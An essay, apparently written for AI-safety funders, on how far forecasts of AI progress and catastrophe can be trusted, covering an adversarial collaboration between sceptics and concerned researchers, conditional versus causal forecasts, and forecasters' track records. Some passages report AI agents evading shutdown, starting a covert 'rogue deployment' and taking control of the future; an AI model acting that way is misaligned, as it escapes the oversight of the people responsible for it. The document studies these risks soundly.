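In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people with very different estimates of AI risk and gave them eight weeks to work out why they disagreed. It called the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on tests that could settle their dispute. Nine superforecasters and two domain experts were sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The other eleven participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. The organisers expected this second group to put the risk above 10%, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them.

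Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that keeps either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of the six said they did so because of policymakers' response to AI, not the sceptics' arguments.

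The two groups seem to have understood each other. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and afterwards each group could describe the other's best arguments much as the other group did. McCluskey's complaint that the XPT's participants knew too little and had too little time to talk applies much less here.

Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about whether the sceptics' failure to raise their estimates counts against the arguments for concern. One commenter said that if careful people with good records spend many hours on a complicated argument and still find it weak, its supporters should trust it less. A participant in the project replied that the organisers had picked these superforecasters because they disagreed. One of the sceptical domain experts accepted this but said that even people picked that way could have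 raised their estimates by a few points, and they didn't. This seems right, but it is evidence of how persuasive sceptics find the arguments, and only indirectly of whether the arguments are correct.

The sides also agreed on more than one would expect from the headline figures. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics put the chance of a wider set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But the median concerned participant expected that by 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

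### Which questions would change their minds

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for questions that might change people's estimates, and forecast the most promising. For each one, participants gave the chance of a yes and the chance of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The researchers calculated the chance of catastrophe if the answer was no, using the rule that today's estimate should equal the average of the possible later ones:

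P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe if yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe if no).

For example, one concerned participant put the risk at 30%. This participant gave a 20% chance that at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI pursue the goals people intend, would halve their risk estimates by 2030. That would lower the participant's estimate to 15%. If it doesn't happen, the participant's estimate has to rise to (30 − 0.2 × 15) ÷ 0.8, or about 34%.

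These are the median answers for some of the most informative questions, along with one about mathematics:

| By 2030 | Sceptics' chance of a yes | Sceptics' risk if yes / no | Concerned group's chance of a yes | Concerned group's risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median XPT superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1.00% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 17% |
| Top superforecasters think a technology able to cause extinction will almost certainly exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% | 40% | 25% / 25% |
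| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 20% | 6% / 32% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 11.5% | 40% / 19% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1.00% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 23% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 10% | 20% / 24% |

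(Each figure is a separate median, so the rows don't follow the formula exactly.)

On average, each side expected to learn most from whether people like themselves change their minds. This makes sense if superforecasters and alignment researchers will have seen important new evidence by then, but a funder still wouldn't know what that evidence would be. The answers to some popular questions would make no difference to the views of the median participant in either group. These included whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year, and whether AI would write top-ten phone apps and publish review articles on its own.

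The best question for bringing the two sides together asks whether METR or a similar evaluator will conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models can do all three things in real-world conditions. A yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, to 1%. But sceptics considered a yes very unlikely, so most of the expected agreement comes from the concerned group becoming a little less worried if the answer is no.

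The effect is small even so. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with two participants whose estimates were 22.9% and 0.2%, a gap of 22.7 points. A yes would widen their gap to 30.3 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. A no would narrow it to 19.2. With a 22% chance of a yes, which is a compromise between their forecasts, the expected gap is

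0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points.

That is about one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues give 1.2 points, apparently because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

The sceptics expected their estimates to change little partly because they were already confident that the risk was low. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%. But the sceptics might still change their minds a great deal if something surprised them.

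The mathematics question now looks settled because AI solved a Millennium Problem in 2026, although the project left the official ruling to a panel. The sceptics made the better forecast, giving it a 20% chance against the concerned group's 10%. If participants update as they said they would, the sceptics' estimate of catastrophe will barely rise and the concerned group's will fall by a few points. A funder who used this one result to decide whom to trust about catastrophe would move towards the sceptics, but one who used the Olympiad medal, also a test of AI's mathematical ability, would move towards the XPT's more worried experts.

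The question about evaluators was still open in the spring of 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without people's knowledge. But in a passage quoted by Futurism, METR judged that they couldn't have hidden a large one if the company had actively investigated. Starting a minimal rogue deployment falls short of evading shutdown in the real world. AI has improved since, so the answer could change well before 2030.

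Most of the other questions will also resolve by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much the results should affect trust in the two sides' estimates for 2100.

### From a benchmark score to a strategy

A benchmark score matters for strategy only if it reflects something AI can do in the real world, that ability leads to harm, and a safety programme prevents some of the harm. A forecaster can be right about one of these conditions and wrong about the next.

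Researchers can test how well benchmark scores predict real work, and forecasters have erred in both directions about how useful AI would be. They expected AI to help much more than it did in METR's trial with programmers and Active Site's trial with laboratory novices. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half. Revenue is a rough measure of how useful customers find AI, so accuracy on the benchmark evidently didn't ensure accuracy about AI's usefulness.

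There is much less evidence on how ability leads to harm, because nobody can run a trial of a catastrophe. The biological-risk study asked experts to estimate this step, but they probably overestimated how much it would matter if AI passed a virology test. In the adversarial collaboration, the two sides disagreed widely about this step, though both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. If a catastrophe requires such AI, the sceptics' figures imply about a 0.13% chance that one follows by 2100 (0.12% ÷ 90%), and the concerned group's imply about 23% (20% ÷ 88%). Knowing exactly when AI will reach that level might shift both figures, but it wouldn't explain why they differ by a factor of more than 150.

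The sceptics argued that killing everyone is extremely hard and that people would react to early signs of danger. The concerned group replied that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans spread across the world and many large mammals died out. They also expected competition to push companies to take risks. The difficulty of killing the last survivors isn't the main disagreement, since the concerned group put the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years at 32%, while the sceptics put it at 1%. A good record of forecasting MATH scores is weak evidence about who is right on any of these questions.

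People can also mean different things by harm. One commenter on the institute's summary thought the project's definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI. He thought AI was more likely to take control of the future while the economy grew and many people survived. A programme designed to prevent extinction might do nothing to prevent such a takeover.

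The effect of a safety programme is the hardest step to check. Experts in the biological-risk study estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk, but nobody has been able to compare those estimates with outcomes. Even a high estimate of risk doesn't justify a programme that wouldn't reduce it. Lowering the estimate also doesn't always change the decision. One of the sceptics, for example, said the policy response to a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity should be the same as to a 25% chance.

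An invented example shows what can happen when a funder scores only the first part of this chain. The reduction in risk is the product of the three other columns:

| | Dangerous ability arrives | Catastrophe if it does | Share the programme prevents | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 60% | 5% | 10% | 0.3 points |
| Forecaster A | 60% | 20% | 10% | 1.2 points |
| Forecaster B | 15% | 20% | 10% | 0.3 points |

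If the funder scored A and B on their forecasts of ability, it would trust A, who makes the programme look four times as valuable as it is. B gets the right answer only because two errors cancel. The funder would do better to use A's forecast of when the ability will arrive and ask somebody else about the harm. To do that, it would need to ask a separate question about each step, rather than one question about the chance of catastrophe.

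### Forecasts of what a decision would cause

To judge a programme, a funder needs to compare the chance of catastrophe with it and without it. A plain forecast of catastrophe gives neither figure. Participants in the adversarial collaboration gave conditional forecasts, which are the chance of an outcome *Y* if *X* happens, written P(*Y* | *X*). Funders need causal forecasts, which are the chance of *Y* if someone steps in and makes *X* happen, written P(*Y* | do(*X*)), and these can differ greatly from conditional ones.

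*Introducing Decision Forecasts*, a post by FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, gives an example. The author asked Claude Opus 5 about a US law to pause the training of the most advanced AI before the end of 2026. The model gave a 62% chance of an AI-caused event with more than $1 billion in damage if the law passed, and 8% if it didn't. It put the chance of the law passing at only 1.5%, and explained that Congress would almost certainly pass it only after a shock, which would also make the damage more likely. The gap between the two forecasts therefore doesn't show that the law itself would raise the risk.

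Such a shock is a confounder, meaning something that affects both the condition and the outcome. With invented numbers for 10,000 possible futures, a law that makes disasters less likely can appear to make them more likely:

| | Futures with the law | Disasters | Futures without the law | Disasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a shock | 120 | 72 (60%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| No shock | 20 | 1 (5%) | 9,780 | 685 (7%) |
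| All futures | 140 | 73 (52%) | 9,860 | 749 (8%) |

The law helps whether or not there is a shock. But most futures with the law also have a shock, so disasters happen in 52% of the futures with the law and only 8% of those without it. If the law passed in all 10,000 futures, there would be 610 disasters, compared with 846 if it passed in none, so the law cuts the risk by 28%. A policymaker who relied on the conditional forecasts of 52% and 8% would oppose a useful law, even though both forecasts are perfectly accurate.

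The adversarial collaboration's figures need the same caution. The median concerned participant put the risk at 18% if the US government adopted at least five of twelve proposed AI policies, and at 28% if it didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that such figures don't isolate the effect of the policies, since a government might adopt them because AI had become alarming. Adopting them might also show that a government handles AI well in other ways, which would make the policies look more effective than they are. Similarly, some concerned participants said they'd be less worried if evaluators found dangerous abilities in AI, because that would mean the evaluations were working.

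One remedy is to include possible confounders in the question. Alexander describes asking for a separate forecast for every combination of the relevant variables, then comparing combinations that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no variables give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to forecast but not for AI. The method works only if the list includes the confounders that matter. At least one company does something similar, but Alexander says there are no studies of how well it works.

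FutureSearch tells its AI forecaster to imagine advising the decision-maker. The company recommends this only if a specific person is deciding, gives the forecaster the relevant context, will act soon, and can't easily undo the choice. These conditions leave less room for outside events to cause the decision, and most grants meet them. A law passed by Congress meets few of them, and FutureSearch says it hasn't solved its own example. It has tested the underlying forecaster on ordinary questions, but it supports the causal version by reading the AI's reasoning, not by scoring causal forecasts.

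Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because organisers can score one only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 1.5% chance, they need about 67 questions to expect to score one. Causal forecasts are even harder to score, since nobody can see what would have happened if the decision had gone the other way.

The limited evidence available comes from AI forecasters. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a condition was. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought AI had caught up with top superforecasters on ordinary questions but was still worse on conditional ones. They were working on an experiment to measure this.

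### Replaying history in a strategy game

To test causal forecasts, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on the *Civilization* series. Researchers can replay a saved game with one thing changed and see what happens with and without the change. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes the first version. Forecasters receive a report on each civilisation's cities, technology, money and conflicts after 60 turns, and predict what will have happened 30 to 210 turns later. For causal questions, the researchers copy the saved game, switch one civilisation's government to a republic or give it 500 gold, and let the game continue.

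In the early results, AI forecasts were much worse at longer horizons. Across nine models, the average Brier score on yes-or-no questions was 0.205 at 30 turns and 0.264 at 210 turns, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The forecast ranges were also poorly calibrated. Lee and colleagues cite a related analysis in which, at the longest horizons, about half of the outcomes for a civilisation's treasury fell below the forecast's 10th percentile, when only a tenth should have.

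On the causal questions, knowing about the change apparently improved all nine models' forecasts a little. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.360 on questions about the switch to a republic, compared with 0.169 on the ordinary versions. It scored 0.165 when the stated condition changed nothing, so conditional wording alone doesn't explain the difference. Lee and colleagues describe these causal tests as demonstrations. The human trial was even smaller. Ten people answered 24 questions and did about as well as assigning equal probability to every range of values.

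Alexander thinks the game Freeciv could be informative even though the real world is harder to forecast, because the differences in difficulty between ordinary, conditional and causal questions may be similar in both. This is plausible for errors of reasoning, such as mistaking a sign of danger for its cause. It's less plausible for forecasts of an AI catastrophe, because Freeciv has fixed rules and computer opponents that follow them, whereas people who disagree about AI risk disagree partly about what the rules are.

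The game would also let researchers compare forecasters' accuracy at 30 turns with their accuracy at 210. Nobody can make the equivalent comparison for AI risk before the end of the century. Similar accuracy at both ranges in Freeciv wouldn't prove that skill at forecasting next year's AI extends to 2100. But if the best short-range forecasters lost their lead even in a game with fixed rules, funders would have less reason to expect it to last in the real world.

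## Whether any other guide does better

A funder who gives up on crowd forecasts still needs another source of dates for AI progress. They could apply a simple rule, such as continuing past trends, or they could use forecasts from people who run AI companies, specialists who have built detailed models, or AI systems. All of these sources have produced predictions that others can check, though the records are short and mostly cover different questions.

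### Simple rules

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the XPT's participants with two rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. Over the 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters failed to beat either rule, despite dozens of hours of work per person. The median forecast did better, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

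The institute thinks the choice of questions partly explains the result. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen. For those, the no-change rule amounts to a forecast of 0%, which earns a perfect score. Other questions were about things that change slowly. If a price has risen by about 3% a year for a decade, a forecast that extends the trend for two more years will usually be off by only a point or two. A forecaster who shifts that forecast by ten points because of a new policy will usually do worse, even if the policy has a small effect.

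Gains on AI benchmarks are neither rare nor slow. Taken literally, the no-change rule gave AI zero chance of winning Olympiad gold, so its log loss was infinite when AI won. The rule also can't overestimate the best score to date, because that score can't go down.

The institute reports the rules' accuracy only for all 38 questions together, but the second year of the Hypermind contest allows a small comparison on AI alone. Here the rules use the scores from 2021 and June 2022 to predict those of June 2023:

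| Forecast for June 2023 | Error on MMLU, in points | Error on MATH, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 19 too low | 19 too low |
| Same rise in points | 5 too high | 24 too high |
| Same rise in log-odds | 2 too low | 24 too high |
| Hypermind crowd | 14 too low | 6 too low |
| Steinhardt | 3 too low | 3 too high |

The trend rules beat the crowd on MMLU but did much worse on MATH, where nearly all of the previous year's rise had come from Minerva. Averaged over both benchmarks, the crowd was off by about 10 points and the trend rules by 13 or 14. Steinhardt did best by starting from the trends and then asking what could speed progress up or slow it down. Two questions are too few to rank the methods, but these results don't support a funder replacing human forecasters with trend extrapolation.

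Trend extrapolation also requires choosing which past years to use. Cotra's extrapolations of METR's time horizon to the end of 2026 ranged from 16 to 54 hours, depending on that choice. Someone who chooses the years after the outcome is known can make the method look very accurate.

It is fairer to judge a line that someone published in advance. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extrapolated AI systems' scores on ForecastBench and projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026 the institute announced that several systems had probably done so. If that is right, the line was a few months too slow and well within its own range. (Some people dispute the announcement, for reasons that matter to anyone who wants to rely on AI forecasters.)

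### The people who run AI companies

In Todd's scoring of the 18 months to October 2026, AI company leaders were almost the only group to overestimate progress, and they did so only slightly. His rule is to read their "six months" as six to eighteen months, which fits the best-documented case.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. About seven months later he said the 90% prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held "on many teams". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the company's average closer to 50%, counting only code that staff had merged into shared projects. The post's guess was that 90% would come nine to fifteen months after the original prediction.

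AI may have taken about ten months to reach 90%. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. If so, Amodei's 90% forecast came true at most about seven months late, and his more hedged claim about essentially all code came true on time. But Cherny gave no measurements, and he was praising his own product. Amodei also hadn't limited the forecast to Anthropic, and it looks worse for the software industry as a whole. The percentage also means less than it seems to. Redwood Research guessed that even at 90%, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write code of little value.

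Other leaders' forecasts failed more clearly. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. A year later, Newport's *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* tried to explain why they hadn't. Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tracker, marks both forecasts as missed, along with Amodei's 90%, and counts only one of its five settled forecasts as a success. That figure deserves little weight, because the tracker collects the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be the most extreme, and marks a forecast that was a few months late the same as one that was decades off.

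Most of these statements can't be scored properly because they have no probability attached. Altman only said that agents "may" join the workforce, which could mean a 20% chance or an 80% chance. One prediction collected in *2025 in AI predictions* does have a number, a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Problem in 2025. None did, so the prediction gets a Brier score of 0.36, where lower is better. The top forecasters who gave AI a 5% chance of solving one during 2026 will get about 0.90. The enthusiast's prediction was wrong, but it was a better guide to what was coming than the experts' forecast, which had looked prudent.

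Sceptics have had successes too. The same collection credits the psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of AI hype, with correctly predicting that no system would solve more than four of a list of tasks by the end of 2025. But Todd notes that when Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast the coming progress in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy".

Company leaders can see their unreleased models, which gives them a real advantage in forecasting. They also gain when investors and customers expect fast progress, as Redwood Research points out about Amodei. Their record since early 2025 doesn't show whether their forecasts reflect knowledge or this incentive, because someone who always says "soon" will look well informed whenever progress is fast. The same problem arises with the XPT's domain experts, who expected rapid progress in climate technology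 as well as AI. To find out whether leaders' knowledge improves their forecasts, one would have to score those forecasts through a period of disappointing progress, and there hasn't been one recently.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about how AI might automate first coding and then AI research. The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. Lifland, who had taken part in the Hypermind contest, co-wrote it. The scenario contains many numbers, so its authors can compare the pace of real events with the story's.

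They express the answer as a pace. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out, and the scenario had it reaching $500 billion two months later, in June 2025. It took six months, until October, so its valuation grew at about a third of the predicted pace.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimate that overall progress was roughly 65% as fast as AI 2027 predicted. They had predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. But OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they predicted.

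The authors later raised the overall figure to about 75%, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August gave a range of 70% to 90%. Some of that increase may come from a change in what they counted, because the August figures left out the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-Bench. The figure also depends on the averaging method. The February grading would already have given 75% if it had averaged over individual predictions instead of categories. The authors also graded their own predictions, although they published the predictions and results in a spreadsheet.

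By the autumn of 2026, the scenario's revenue figures were too low. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that point, according to Todd.

On a rough comparison, the scenario's error looks smaller than the crowds'. If real progress moved at 75% of the scenario's pace, the scenario was too fast by a third. LEAP's experts expected the length of task that AI can do to double every 216 days, when the trend since 2024 was a doubling every 118 days, so they expected about 55% of the recent pace. The comparison is rough because the two measures differ and the LEAP forecast hasn't resolved. The scenario also described the course its authors thought most likely, and their median forecasts were later.

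A measured pace also gives a simple way to update a scenario. *AI 2027* has AI going from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is about 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those become

21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 32 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 49 months,

or late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, they become the second half of 2027 to late 2028. This assumes that the events will come in the predicted order and that the pace will stay the same. The authors expected it to fall, because companies couldn't keep adding computing power and staff so quickly.

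### How the scenario's authors changed their minds

Kokotajlo and Lifland have given dates for AI that can at least match the best human experts in nearly all mental work. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their medians up to January 2026, and the last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that they reported in April:

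| When they gave it | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022, up to July | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland forecast 2060 partly because he assumed that people in AI safety were biased towards early dates. He moved to 2050 after the first Hypermind results, saying that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU. Scoring earlier forecasts moved his long-range forecast in the right direction, though the change now looks much too small.

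Both men moved to later dates during 2025. Lifland's reasons included corrections to their model and METR's trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. They then moved to earlier dates again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that new models had kept to the fast trend in METR's time horizon, so the forecasters shortened their estimates of its doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of how long a task AI must handle before it can replace a company's programmers, from three years of human work to one.

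In August they hardly moved. Then in November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If speed-ups multiply, AI's part of a doubling is

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7,

which is the figure that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest of their models' forecasts had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of that size by November. All of them now think that AI able to replace the world's best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In August the most bullish of them, Kokotajlo, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

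So even specialists with a detailed model, who already expected faster progress than nearly anyone else, were surprised by its speed. They responded within weeks, whereas LEAP's panellists still seemed to be using the slow trend two years after it had ended. But if Kokotajlo's latest view is right, a funder who started a three-year programme in January 2026 because his median was then the end of 2030 would have chosen the wrong programme and would now be almost a third of the way through it.

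The November update may not be a better guide. It relies most on METR's report, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At 1.3 times, by the same calculation, AI accounts for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. Lifland and colleagues say they wrote quickly and reached no strong conclusions about why their model had been wrong. Several simpler extrapolations also give dates of 2027 or mid-2028, but most leave out any further acceleration, and some rely on Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity.

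### AI systems as forecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that it couldn't statistically distinguish the best AI systems from the superforecasters' median on ForecastBench. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms, which often call for judgement about one-off events. But the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate their performance.

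Metaculus runs contests in which people and AI systems forecast at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten Metaculus professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer of 2026. That lead is far too small to distinguish from chance, and it was down from 20 points a year earlier. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

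In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected to the ForecastBench result. Sports or climate records could answer some of the market questions, and an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. Dominus (2026) followed up in *The Copier Line* by testing 527 ForecastBench entries against the market prices. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

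The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 on these questions without seeing the market price, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. With the price they scored 68.1, less than the 70.9 they would have scored by repeating it. These are basic models, and the best systems do their own research. But a safety funder mostly needs answers to questions that no well-informed market covers, and the evidence for AI forecasters on those questions is much weaker than the headline suggests.

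AI forecasters seem to make the same mistake that critics complain about in human forecasters. Alexander thinks they have also underestimated AI progress every year. One plausible reason is that they learn from text that is months or years old, much of it by people who expected slower progress. Most questions in ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests are about other subjects, so a system could do well on both and still underestimate AI progress.

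Asking several AI systems helps less than one might hope. On 568 resolved questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, even though three companies had developed them separately. Averaging *n* forecasts whose errors have the same variance and a correlation of *r* leaves a fraction

(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*

of that variance. For three independent forecasters this is a third, but with *r* = 0.77 it is about 85%. The pattern of these systems' errors across subjects also closely resembled that of human crowds before ChatGPT appeared. The resemblance disappeared on later questions, so it is unclear how far AI forecasters still share human errors.

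AI forecasters' main advantage is speed. de Neufville says an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. He also thinks decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would change it, more than they need a single probability. A funder could ask an AI forecaster for new answers every month under many assumptions, which would be far too expensive with a human panel. The funder would still need another way to check whether all those answers were too low.

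### Using a forecast that tends to be too low

None of these guides is good enough to replace the others, but a funder can put them side by side. Suppose some safeguards must be ready before AI can complete 40-hour tasks, a working week for a person, 80% of the time. METR's best result in early May 2026 was 3.1 hours. Getting from there to 40 hours takes log₂(40 ÷ 3.1) ≈ 3.7 doublings, so the date depends on how long each doubling takes:

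| Assumption | Time to double | 40-hour tasks arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Pace implied by LEAP's experts | 216 days | July 2028 |
| The same, with half the measured error removed | 160 days | December 2027 |
| Trend since 2024 | 118 days | July 2027 |
| An invented faster case | 90 days | April 2027 |

The second row is a compromise for a funder who expects part of the panel's error to persist. It uses the geometric mean, √(216 × 118) ≈ 160. Removing the whole error would replace the panel's forecast with the trend. A partial correction makes sense because the record of underestimates comes from only a few separate surprises, and panellists may already have adjusted.

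A twelve-month programme that starts in January 2027 is useful only if the panel is right. A six-month programme finishes at the start of July, about two weeks before the trend reaches 40 hours, but too late in the faster case. It finishes in time as long as each doubling takes more than about 114 days. The funder can ask forecasters for the probability of that, which is easier to act on than a median date. Because the trend is so close to this threshold, the funder should probably shorten the programme or put the most useful part first.

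Mechanical corrections work in some settings. Metaculus' *FutureEval* found that most winning bots combine several forecasts, adjust the result for past miscalibration, and keep it between a minimum and a maximum. But those bots answer many short questions, so their makers can measure the errors well. Nobody has a comparable number of results on AI progress.

The AI Digest survey shows what can go wrong with fewer. In their second year, the Hypermind forecasters had predicted 72% of the actual rise on MATH. Suppose a cautious funder had therefore divided every rise that the survey's respondents predicted for 2025 by 0.72:

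| Benchmark | Median forecast | After the correction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 88% | 101% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 73% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 74% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 55% | 40.7% |

The correction would have improved the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld, but it would have ruined an almost perfect forecast for FrontierMath and produced an impossible one for SWE-Bench. The average error would have risen from about 10 points to 11. Epoch AI judges in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* that most of the survey's medians were fairly good. Applying the correction to all AI forecasts would do even more harm, because the Metaculus forecasts that Prieto analysed for Open Philanthropy were already too high on computing power and publications.

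Preparing too early also has a downside. In the earlier example of the quick and slow programmes, a funder who wrongly chooses the quick one loses 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the chance that powerful AI comes early. If *p* is really 5%, that loss is 0.9, as large as the loss from wrongly choosing the slow programme when *p* is 95%. Funders who feel that being caught unprepared is worse than wasting money on haste should include that in the values they give the programmes without changing the probability, because raising both would count the same worry twice.
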